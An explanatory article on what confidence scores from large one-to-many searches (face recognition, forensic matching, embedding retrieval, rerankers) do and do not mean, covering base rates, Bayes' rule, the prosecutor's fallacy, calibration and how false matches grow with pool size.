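# What a model's confidence number should mean when it searches millions of candidates

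## Scores, probabilities and searches over many candidates

Many computer systems identify things by searching for them. They compare one item, such as a photograph of a face, with a large collection of stored items and return the ones that resemble it most, usually with a number beside each. Police search mugshots this way, and forensic laboratories compare DNA from crime scenes with profiles in a database. Document-retrieval systems rank web pages or case files by relevance to a question. Biologists use software to screen very large numbers of protein pairs for the few that bind. Language models that work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, also run searches and report the results, sometimes with a percentage or a phrase like "almost certainly".

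People often read the number as the probability that the match is right, and that reading can have serious consequences. Police arrested Robert Dillon on a "93% match" from a face search. To turn a search score into a probability, an analyst also has to know how often true and false matches produce such a score, and how common true matches were to begin with.

### What a search does

Suppose a shop's camera has recorded a thief's face, and the police have photographs of five people. The camera image is the query, also called the probe in biometrics (the measurement of bodies to identify people). The five photographs are the candidate pool, or gallery. Software turns each image into a list of numbers and compares the query's list with each of the others. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is the software's rating, on its own scale, of how alike the query and that candidate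 are. Say Adams scores 0.41, Baker 0.78, Clark 0.35, Davis 0.83 and Evans 0.62. The software sorts the scores and reports the top three candidates in order, which are Davis, Baker and Evans.

If we remove Davis's photograph from the pool and search again, Baker comes first, at 0.78. Nothing about the thief has changed, and the search would have put somebody first whoever was in the pool. We can't tell from the ranking whether Davis is the thief and Baker merely looks similar, or whether the police have never photographed the thief and Davis was a false match too.

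This procedure is a one-to-many search. A one-to-one check involves only one candidate. When a traveller at a passport gate claims to be Davis, the gate compares the traveller's face only with the photograph in Davis's passport, and opens if the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen. Both procedures may compare faces in the same way and score them on the same scale. But at the gate the passport determines the candidate, whereas a search selects the candidate by score. Each extra candidate in a search is another chance for a lookalike to score highest, so false matches become more common as the pool grows.

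Real systems differ in how they compute scores and whether they set a threshold. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that a sizeable minority of search algorithms use an index instead of comparing the query with every entry, and that their scores differ from those of a series of one-to-one comparisons. A casino looking for known cheats needs a high threshold to avoid alarms for ordinary customers. Police investigators usually set no threshold, so the software returns the most similar candidates whether or not the wanted person is in the database, and a human reviewer has to judge whether any of them match.

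The police practice may help an investigator who has no other lead. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) searched 12 million mugshots with one badly blurred photograph, one algorithm ranked the right person 16th and another 42nd. A strict threshold would have excluded that person. Without one, however, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns a page of wrong people.

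According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a 12-million-person mugshot database, given good photographs of cooperative subjects. That figure measures how often a search finds a person who is in the database. It is not the probability that a returned face is the right one, because some searches are for people who are not in the database.

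### Bayes' rule in odds form

The investigator wants the posterior probability, which is the probability that the match is true given both the base rate and the evidence. The base rate is how common true matches are among the cases considered, before anyone sees the score. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the match is true than if it is false.

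Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. With M for "the match is true", E for the evidence, and P(M | E) for the probability of M given E, the same rule is

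P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)]

To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives the example of a patient with a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The prior odds of a fracture are therefore 1 to 19. A CT scan detects 85% of such fractures and is falsely positive in 25% of wrists without one, so a positive scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.25 = 3.4. The posterior odds are 3.4 to 19, which means a positive scan raises the probability of a fracture from 5% to about 15%, and the bone is still probably intact.

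The two factors tend to come from different people. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) sets out the rule that in court the forensic expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. Similarly, the developer of search software can measure how scores are distributed for true and false pairs, but does not know how often a particular customer's queries have a right answer in the pool.

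### The screening problem

The best-known test of whether people combine the two factors is a short medical puzzle. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test for it misses no cases, but 5% of healthy people test positive. Someone tests positive, and nothing else is known about them. How likely are they to have the disease?

The prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 999, or roughly 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so about one in 51 people who test positive is ill.

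Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys put the question to doctors and medical students in 1978. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that 18% gave the right answer and 45% said 95%. The popular wrong answer is what remains after subtracting the 5% false positive rate from 100%, with the rarity of the disease playing no part. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect: judging how probable something is in a particular case while giving little or no weight to how common it is in general. (The 1978 wording did not mention missed cases, so respondents had to assume there were none. That omission does not rescue the answer of 95%, since missed cases could only push the true figure below 2%.)

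In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave 553 US primary-care practitioners a version of the question that did say the test caught every case. The median answer was again 95%.

It is less clear how far base-rate neglect explains such answers. Johnson and Tubau note that the typical errors change with the format of the question, and that some people make the opposite mistake of answering with the base rate alone. When the psychologists Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the problem as counts of people and asked how many of those testing positive would be ill, 72% got it right. People seem to have much less trouble when the problem gives the false positives as 50 people than when they have to work out that number from percentages.

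People can get the base rate itself wrong. Morgan and colleagues also described realistic patients to practitioners, including a man with foul-smelling urine and no other urinary symptoms. After a positive culture, the practitioners' median estimate of the chance that he had a urinary tract infection was 80%, but the evidence supported 8.3% at most. The median likelihood ratio implied by their answers was 9, the same as in the medical literature, so they had not overreacted to the test. Their estimate was too high because they had started from 20%, when the evidence supported no more than 1%.

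OpenAI's language model GPT-4 showed the same split in October 2023, when Rodman, Buckley and colleagues ran each of the survey's questions on it 100 times (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). Its median answer to the abstract puzzle, which supplied the numbers to multiply, was 2%, which is correct. For the man with the positive urine culture, it had to make its own starting estimate, which was 26%, and its median answer after the test result was 90%, worse than the clinicians'.

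Searching a million candidates is like screening a million people for a disease that at most one of them has, so the base rate matters even more than it does in the clinic.

### Resemblance, swapped conditionals and missing base rates

Three mistakes can all end with somebody announcing a 95% match, and they are easy to run together.

One mistake is to treat a similarity score as a probability. The National Academies warn that a face-similarity score cannot be read as a probability or a "percentage match". Each developer picks its own scale, and while 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, others use 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3. Even a perfect measure of similarity would not measure identity, because different people can look alike. NIST placed a photograph of one adult sister among 12 million photographs of unrelated people and searched with a photograph of the other sister. Every algorithm tested ranked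 the first sister's photograph as the top match.

The prosecutor's fallacy mistakes the chance of a match if the suspect is innocent for the chance that the suspect is innocent given a match. Thompson and Schumann (1987) named it in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. An experienced deputy district attorney had told one of them that a blood type shared by 10% of the population made a matching defendant 90% likely to be guilty. They replied that by the same logic, if every lawyer and a tenth of the population owned a briefcase, a man with a briefcase would be 90% likely to be a lawyer. This is wrong because there are far more non-lawyers than lawyers. The blood match has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it would raise a prior probability of guilt of 20% to 71%.

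"If someone else left this stain, the chance of a match is one in a billion" is about the evidence, while "The chance that someone else left this stain is one in a billion" is about the suspect. The two statements are easy to confuse, partly because they differ by only a few words. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2017), a guide for barristers, gives an example of this confusion from the English case of R v Doheny. An expert put the chance of finding the combined DNA and blood-group profile at about 1 in 40 million. When then asked how likely it was that someone other than Doheny was the source, the expert gave the same figure. The Court of Appeal allowed Doheny's appeal.

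The guide also gives the example of a population of 10,000 containing one criminal, whose blood has a feature found in one person in 1,000. The criminal matches, and so do about nine innocent people. A person who matches therefore has a 90% chance of being innocent if nothing else is known about them, even though an innocent person has only about a 0.1% chance of matching.

Wording affects how often people make the swap. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 undergraduates a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's mask. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if the suspect were innocent, and 16 of those 72 put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%. The other half read that 2% of people had such hair, about 20,000 in a city of a million, and 3 of those 72 answered 98%. However, 12 readers of the second wording gave the match no weight, compared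 with 6 readers of the first. Thompson and Schumann call this error the defense attorney's fallacy.

An analyst can ignore the base rate without swapping the two conditional probabilities. They may understand that the 5% describes healthy people and still never ask how many people are healthy. The two mistakes often lead to the same answer, so nobody can tell which one a doctor made from an answer of 95%. Cuellar brings them together by describing the prosecutor's fallacy as treating the likelihood ratio as if it were the posterior odds, which amounts to assuming prior odds of one to one. The mistakes still need different fixes, because careful phrasing can prevent a swap, but accounting for the base rate requires an estimate of it.

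### Calibration holds for a mix of cases

When a system reports a real probability, the usual test is calibration, meaning agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the statements are right in a given mix of cases. If the system is calibrated, nine in ten of the matches it labels 90% are true.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) points out that a perfectly calibrated classifier is not necessarily a perfect one. For example, a machine that gave everyone in the screening problem a probability of 0.1%, without testing anybody, would be perfectly calibrated but useless to patients.

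The definition should include the mix of cases because the same evidence supports different probabilities in different places. In the screening problem, where one person in 1,000 is ill, someone who tests positive has a 2% chance of having the disease. With the same test, that chance is about 17% where one person in 100 is ill and 69% where one in ten is. A device that printed "2%" on every positive result would be right in the first setting and far too low in the last, even though the test itself was not at fault.

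*Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* describes a risk model built on patients in Heidelberg, 46% of whom had significant cancer. The model overestimated the risk at a London hospital where the figure was 29%, which its developers attributed mainly to the difference in prevalence. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) adds that if prevalence shifts by different amounts in different groups, the resulting error also differs between the groups.

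A change in prevalence alone is easy to correct, because the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the prior odds need adjusting. Often, though, more than prevalence changes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that patients also differ between hospitals in severity and risk factors, so estimates from a specialist centre may be invalid at a regional hospital, or even at a specialist centre in another country.

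Search systems face both problems. Suppose a developer tests a face search only on people who are in the pool, and finds that 90% of top matches above a certain score are correct. A police force then runs it on street-camera images of people who mostly have no mugshot on file. The images are worse, so the scores behave differently, and most of the searches have no correct match to find. The developer's 90% figure would be wrong here for both reasons.

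## Finding out what the number measures

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of NIST slides, gives the scores that four algorithms assigned to one pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart.

| Algorithm | Year | Similarity score | False match rate at that score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 011 | 2024 | 6803.72 | below 0.0000005 | strong match |
| Paravision 020 | 2025 | 0.4118 | below 0.0000005 | strong match |
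| Cogent Thales A20A | 2014 | 2521 | 0.48 | failed match |
| NEC E20A | 2014 | 0.562 | 0.002 | failed match |

The scores alone don't distinguish the failures from the strong matches. NEC's 0.562 was a failure, even though it is higher than Paravision's 0.4118, which was a strong match. The false match rate does distinguish them. It is the share of comparisons between non-matching items that reach a threshold, which here is the score itself. On the Thales algorithm, almost half of all pairs of different people score 2521 or more, so that score is hardly evidence of a match. On Paravision's, fewer than one such pair in two million reaches 0.4118.

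Reading NEC's 0.002 as "a 0.2% chance of error" would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. But the false match rate does let readers compare scores from different algorithms, which the raw numbers don't.

### Cosine similarity between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a face, a sentence or a protein (face-recognition engineers usually call it a "template"). After training on many examples, the network gives similar lists to items that are alike in the relevant way. An embedding often has hundreds of numbers, and we can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

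Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two embeddings, is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for opposite arrows. The formula doesn't measure how often pairs with a cosine of 0.96 match.

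Whether 0.8 is high and 0.1 is low depends on the model. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a user complained about one text-embedding model (GiliGold, in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*). "Beautiful" and "wound" had a cosine similarity of 0.847, and the random keystrokes "ajkshdk" scored 0.824 against "here". The developer replied that only the order of the scores matters, and suggested that anyone who wanted a wider spread could subtract 0.85, double the result and divide by 0.3. That turns the 0.847 for "beautiful" and "wound" into −0.02 without changing the ranking of any pair.

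In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six widely used text encoders, the models that produce the embeddings, on sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 on one encoder and 0.189 on another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of all the pairs, depending on the encoder.

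The six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86 against the human ratings. But any two encoders disagreed 8% to 15% of the time about which of two sentence pairs was more similar. Refitting each encoder's scores to the human ratings fixed most of the difference in scale, but it can't remove disagreements about order.

Engineers therefore have to set a separate threshold for each model. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a cosine similarity of 0.71 indicates a strong match on one small model, while another model scores most pairs of distinct items near 0.85 and needs a threshold of about 0.92 for results of the same quality.

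### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

A stronger criticism is that, for some models, the cosine has no fixed value. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) argues this using recommender systems, which learn one embedding for each user and one for each item. These systems predict how much a user will like a film from the dot product of the user's and the film's embeddings. Engineers often use the cosine between two films' embeddings to judge how alike the films are, although nobody trained the system for that.

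Suppose film A has the embedding (1, 1), film B has (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first number in every film's embedding by 10 and dividing the first number in every user's by 10 changes the films to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the user to (0.2, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, so the recommendations stay the same, but the cosine between the films is now 99/101, or 0.98. Dividing the films' first number by 10 and multiplying the users' by 10 would instead have made the cosine −0.98.

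Developers usually add a penalty for large values to stop the model from fitting noise, and the form of that penalty determines whether training leaves this freedom. If the penalty applies only to the products of user and item embeddings, any such rescaling is equally good and the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately, stretching one of them adds to the penalty, and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique values are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models, and they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not test any.

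Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, the dimensions can't be stretched arbitrarily, because stretching one would change the lengths. (The proof has a gap, because stretching one dimension while shrinking another can sometimes leave every length at 1, but this is very unlikely in a large and varied set of items.) Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles. Bouhsine also concedes that the criticism holds for recommenders trained on dot products. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on the cosine as a remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

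Most modern face and text encoders are trained on the cosine. Training fixes the vector lengths and gives each model definite cosines, so the objection that cosines are arbitrary is weak against these encoders. But Tacheny's results show that their scales still differ, so a score of 0.8 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared how well the cosine and 18 other simple measures rank pairs on 19 encoders. On ten encoders, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by only 0.001 on average. It gained 0.055 on the other nine, where a few dimensions held an outsized share of the variation between embeddings and so dominated the cosine. Most of the encoders tuned for search were among the ten where the cosine did well.

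### What contrastive training makes a score approximate

Many current encoders learn by contrastive training, which gives their scores a meaning closer to what an investigator needs. In each training step, the model receives a query and N candidates. One candidate is the query's true partner, such as another photograph of the same person, and the other N − 1 come at random from a general collection. The model gives every candidate a positive score, and training pushes the true partner's share of the total as high as possible.

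van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out what the ideal score would be. Write c for the query, p(x) for the probability of drawing candidate x at random, and p(x | c) for the probability of drawing it as the partner of c. If candidate i is the partner, the probability of the whole set is p(xᵢ | c) multiplied by p(x) for each of the others. Dividing by p(x) for all N candidates, which is the same whichever one is the partner, leaves p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ). Each candidate was equally likely to be the partner beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

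P(i is the partner) = [p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ | c) / p(xⱼ)]

The ideal score is therefore proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). This is the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that x is the query's true partner against the hypothesis that x is a random item.

Training can't determine the multiplier that relates scores to likelihood ratios, because multiplying every score by 50 leaves all the shares unchanged. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the multiplier can even differ from one query to the next. The logarithm of a well-trained contrastive score is therefore the log likelihood ratio plus an unknown constant for each query. Suppose two candidates for one query have true likelihood ratios of 1,000 and 10, and two candidates for another query have 1 and 0.01. The model may give both pairs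 the same scores, even though the top candidate has strong evidence behind it in the first search and none in the second.

The same mathematics explains the crowded cosines in GiliGold's thread. These models commonly compute the score as e^(cosine/τ), where τ is the temperature, which the developer sets. The developer in the thread used 0.01. At that temperature, raising the cosine from 0.85 to 0.90 multiplies the score by e⁵, or about 148, so the model can separate partners from strangers sharply even if no cosine falls below 0.7.

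Even an ideal score compares the candidate with random items from the training collection. Suppose a text encoder learned to tell a sentence's partner from random web text, and a law firm uses it to search 50,000 nearly identical contracts. A contract could be far more likely to be the right one than random web text is, but no more likely than the contract filed next to it.

### The softmax example

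Some tools turn their raw outputs into percentages with softmax, the same share-of-the-total calculation that contrastive training uses. For raw outputs z₁, z₂ and so on, the share of candidate i is

e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a search has three candidates with raw outputs 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, their exponentials add up to 9.39, and the top candidate gets 7.39/9.39, or 79%. If the search adds 1,000 candidates, each with an output of 0, the total rises to 1,009.39 and the same candidate gets 0.7%.

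The query, the top candidate and its raw output are unchanged, and only the total in the denominator has grown. Both percentages can be correct if the raw outputs are log likelihood ratios (up to a constant), exactly one candidate is right, and all candidates were equally likely beforehand. In that case the fall to 0.7% is reasonable, because there are now 1,002 rivals, each with a modest chance of being right. If the new candidates had looked much less like the query, with outputs of −10, the top share would have fallen only from 79% to 78%.

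The confidence number becomes misleading when a tool searches all 1,003 candidates but applies softmax only to the three it displays. The tool then prints 79% for a candidate whose share of the whole pool is 0.7%.

Neither figure accounts for the possibility that all the candidates are wrong, because softmax always divides the full 100% among whoever is in the pool. Subtracting 100 from each of the three original outputs makes them −98, −100 and −100, but the top candidate still gets 79%. Even if the police have never photographed the shop thief from the earlier example, the five people in the pool still share 100%.

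Ryu and colleagues' remedy is to include training examples in which no candidate is the true partner. The model's calculation then has an extra term, ν, for "none":

P(i is the partner) = rᵢ / (ν + Σⱼ rⱼ)  and  P(none) = ν / (ν + Σⱼ rⱼ)

Here r is the candidate's score. Multiplying every r by 50 would now change the resulting probabilities, because ν stays fixed, so training can also determine the multiplier. In the three-candidate example, suppose the likelihood ratios really are 7.39, 1 and 1, and "none" was beforehand as probable as the three candidates combined, which makes ν equal to 3. The top candidate then gets 60% and "none" gets 24%. These figures are only as accurate as the assumption about how often the right answer is missing.

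The extra term gave Ryu and colleagues more accurate likelihood ratios, but it did not improve the embeddings' performance on other tasks. A developer who wants only a good ranking has little reason to add it.

### Pairwise classifiers and rerankers

A pairwise classifier takes the query and a single candidate together and gives a number between 0 and 1 for that pair, commonly by putting a raw output z through the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Raw outputs of 2, 0 and 0 for three candidates become 88%, 50% and 50%. Adding 1,000 candidates would not change these figures, and if nothing in the pool resembled the query, every figure could be close to zero.

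These three percentages add up to 188%, so they can't all be posterior probabilities for this search if only one candidate can be right. At best, they are probabilities for a mix of pairs like the one in the training data. If half the training pairs were true matches, the prior odds were 1 to 1, and 88% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 7.39. In a pool of 1,003 with one right answer, the prior odds are 1 to 1,002, and the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of 0.7%, which matches the softmax result for the full pool.

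Document search often uses a related model, a reranker, which reads the query alongside each document on a shortlist and improves the order. Rerankers also tend to give scores between 0 and 1, but their makers don't necessarily present these as probabilities. Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank* says that the rank is the most important output and that the score depends on the query. A Cohere tutorial searches a set of company policies with the query "Are there fitness-related perks?" The top result, a policy offering gym memberships and yoga classes, is plainly the right answer, but its score is 0.116.

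For customers who need a threshold, Cohere suggests choosing 30 to 50 typical queries, pairing each with a document that is only just relevant, and averaging the scores. The average is a rough threshold for relevance in the customer's own material, but it doesn't show what share of the documents above it are relevant. A single threshold will also suit some queries better than others if the score depends on the query.

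The scale can also change without the customer doing anything. Pinecone, which offers Cohere's rerankers through its own service, announced that from August 2026 it would route requests for one model to its successor. The successor returns different scores, so Pinecone told customers to retune any fixed thresholds.

### Percentages from vendors

A vendor can present any of these numbers as a percentage. A cosine of 0.6 becomes 60% if the vendor multiplies it by 100, and 80% if the vendor first adds 1 and halves the result. According to the National Academies, some face-recognition developers also push the scores of matching and non-matching pairs towards opposite ends of the scale, so that most results look decisive.

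Vendors' descriptions can encourage people to misread the score. *Amazon Rekognition Image*, a product page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes face comparison as measuring the "likelihood" that two faces belong to the same person. Elsewhere, AWS cautions that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match, and recommends a 99% threshold where accuracy is important. The default threshold is 80%, which the AWS documentation calls a minimum "confidence level".

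A few vendors tie the score to an error rate, which is much more useful. Alibaba Cloud scores face comparisons from 0 to 100 and documents a false recognition rate of 1 in 100,000 at the default threshold. AIGEN's *Selfie Face Comparison* returns three thresholds with its score, for error rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. A customer can see that a score of 75 passes the 0.1% threshold and misses the 0.01% one, without knowing what 75 means. AIGEN also tells customers not to store the thresholds, because they change.

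### Questions to put to any number

An analyst should first ask what scale the number is on and what false match rate it corresponds to in the exact software version that produced it. If a language model wrote the percentage, the analyst also needs to know whether the model copied it from a search tool or generated it itself.

The next step is to find out which cases the developer used to fit the number or measure its error rate. In Grother's slides, one algorithm's threshold was meant to give a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. Among pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same part of the world, the actual rate ran from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. Grother also shows that very low-resolution images can produce high scores between different people. The National Academies note that a low score can come from a poor photograph as easily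 as from a different face. Face++, another vendor, supplies reference thresholds but tells businesses to check them on their own users and cameras.

An analyst with access to the system can test whether the number depends on the pool by adding a thousand unrelated candidates and repeating the search. If the top candidate's number drops, it at least partly measures how that candidate compares with the others, and it means little unless the reader knows the size and make-up of the pool.

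The analyst can test whether the number accounts for "none of these" by taking a query whose right answer is known, deleting that answer from the pool and searching again. If the new top candidate still gets 79%, the number can't be used to detect that the right answer is missing.

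## Counting the false matches a search will produce

The false match rate applies to a single comparison, but a search can make millions. An analyst who knows the rate at a system's threshold can estimate how many false matches each search will produce.

### The binomial model

Suppose the police search N photographs for somebody who isn't among them, and write f for the false match rate. Each comparison has a probability f of reaching the threshold and 1 − f of staying below it. If the comparisons are independent, all N stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N. Otherwise the search reports at least one wrong person, so

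false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula, called the binomial model, and a shortcut for it. When N × f is well below 1, the rate is close to N × f, so a pool ten times larger causes false alarms in about ten times as many searches.

N × f is also the average number of false matches per search, however large it gets. The figures below are illustrative and assume a false match rate of one in a million.

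| Candidates in the pool | Expected false matches per search | Searches with at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 38,500,000 | 38.5 | almost 100% |

A search of a million candidates produces one false match on average, but some searches produce two or three and 37% produce none. If the right person is in the pool, there are N − 1 wrong candidates instead of N, so the search still produces about as many false matches alongside the true one.

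An operator who wants false alarms in only 1% of searches of a million photographs needs a false match rate of about one in 100 million. Operators usually reach that rate by raising the threshold, which also makes the system miss more true matches.

The number of false matches also depends on the number of searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a casino with photographs of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Only 1 search in 2,000 gives a false alarm, but if the casino searches for each of its 10,000 daily visitors, it gets about five false alarms a day. Staff have to check each one, perhaps by taking more photographs or looking at the visitor's car and companions.

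### Why the best wrong candidate improves

Even without a threshold, as in most police searches, a larger pool makes the highest-scoring wrong candidate more convincing.

Suppose the scores of wrong candidates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Among ten wrong candidates, the highest score is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean among 1,000 candidates and 4.9 among a million. The growth slows because high scores quickly become rare. About one wrong candidate in 1,000 scores more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in a million scores more than 4.75.

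Even slow growth in the highest wrong score can push the true match out of first place. Suppose true matches score on average 5 standard deviations above the mean of the wrong candidates, and both sets of scores have the same spread. The true match then comes first about 95% of the time in a pool of 1,000 but only about 55% of the time in a pool of a million, even though the photographs of the right person and the comparison method are the same.

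Real scores need not follow a bell curve, and a small difference in the upper end of their distribution can matter a great deal in a large pool. Pangelinan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of pool size directly. They found that as the number of people in a face database grows, the scores of the best wrong candidates rise while those of true matches hardly change, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026).

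Argueta and colleagues, who wanted to know whether such lookalikes mislead witnesses in photo lineups, searched pools of police booking photographs of African-American men and recorded the cosine similarity of the best wrong candidate. It averaged 0.181 in a pool of 500 images, 0.249 in a pool of 5,000 and 0.406 in a pool of about 24,000.

These averages show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Each comes from at most eight searches, and the difference between the two smaller pools could be chance. The last jump is bigger than the first, whereas a bell curve would make it smaller. The largest pool came from a later release of the photo collection, which may explain part of that jump.

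An engineer who looks only at one-to-one comparisons between different people will underestimate the top wrong candidate's score in a search. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that the scores of top wrong candidates are typically higher than those of ordinary non-matching pairs, because each is the highest non-matching score in a whole gallery.

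In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2020) simulated people with ten measurable features each and counted how often the right person ranked first. The share fell from about 58% in a pool of 1,000 to under 15% in a pool of 64,000, or about seven percentage points with each doubling. Real faces showed the same steady decline between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The decline must level off eventually, because at that pace the simulated share would reach zero before the pool reached 300,000 people.

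Over the same range, the error rates for single comparisons did not change. A developer could therefore get the same result from one-to-one tests on a small sample and a large one, and not learn how much harder the larger search will be. Friedman and colleagues could restore the lost accuracy by adding features. Better algorithms extract more information from each face, which is presumably how the leading ones can still find the right mugshot among 12 million.

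### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs whenever people choose the best-looking of several options. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

Suppose a company is choosing between three projects that are worth nothing. Its estimates are right on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of £1 million. The highest of the three estimates will average £850,000, all of it error. With 1,000 worthless projects, the highest estimate would average £3.2 million, by the same calculation that applies to the wrong candidates in a search.

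The problem shrinks when one option really is much better than the rest. If the three projects' true values are £1 million apart, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and on average overestimates its choice by £540,000. If they are £3 million apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overestimates by only £70,000. (The original paper gave much smaller overestimates for cases in between, such as £220,000 instead of £540,000. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in the simulation.)

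A face score also depends on lighting, pose and expression, which can raise it by chance. The top candidate out of a million probably scored so high partly by chance, so a second photograph of that candidate would tend to score lower against the query. An investigator who has a second photograph can use it as a partial check, although a real lookalike may score highly both times.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". The company would move each estimate towards the typical value of such projects, and would move noisier estimates further. If it knew that nearly all such projects were worthless, it would expect almost nothing from the winner. The company needs to know how common good projects are to make this adjustment, just as someone interpreting a search result needs to know the base rate.

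### False match rates that differ between groups

The binomial model uses a single false match rate, but face-recognition algorithms confuse some people much more often than others. NIST therefore gives a version of the formula for pools that mix demographic groups. Write fᵢⱼ for the false match rate between someone in group i and someone in group j, and nⱼ for the number of people from group j in the pool. For a search with a photograph of someone from group i,

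false positive identification rateᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − fᵢⱼ)^nⱼ ≈ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ nⱼ

Π means multiplying the terms for all the groups. The approximation on the right adds up the expected false matches from each group and works when that total is small.

NIST illustrates this with an invented pool of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between women and men. The approximation gives a false positive identification rate of 20% for women (the exact figure is 18%) and 0.8% for men. Although women are a minority of the pool, a thousand searches for women who are not in it and a thousand for men who are not in it would produce about 208 false matches, 200 of them for women. The overall rate of about 10% is half the rate for women and 13 times the rate for men.

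The measured differences can be even larger. NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for East European women who were not in the gallery gave a false positive. With one algorithm, about 40% of such searches for East Asian women gave a false positive, about 200 times the rate for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

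Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. NIST adjusts for this by dividing each group's rate by the number of its members in the gallery. That leaves a gap of about 60-fold per comparison, which is due to the algorithm.

The adjustment ignores false matches between groups, which were generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group. Because they are so rare, the total size of a pool can be misleading. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but does not noticeably affect searches for women.

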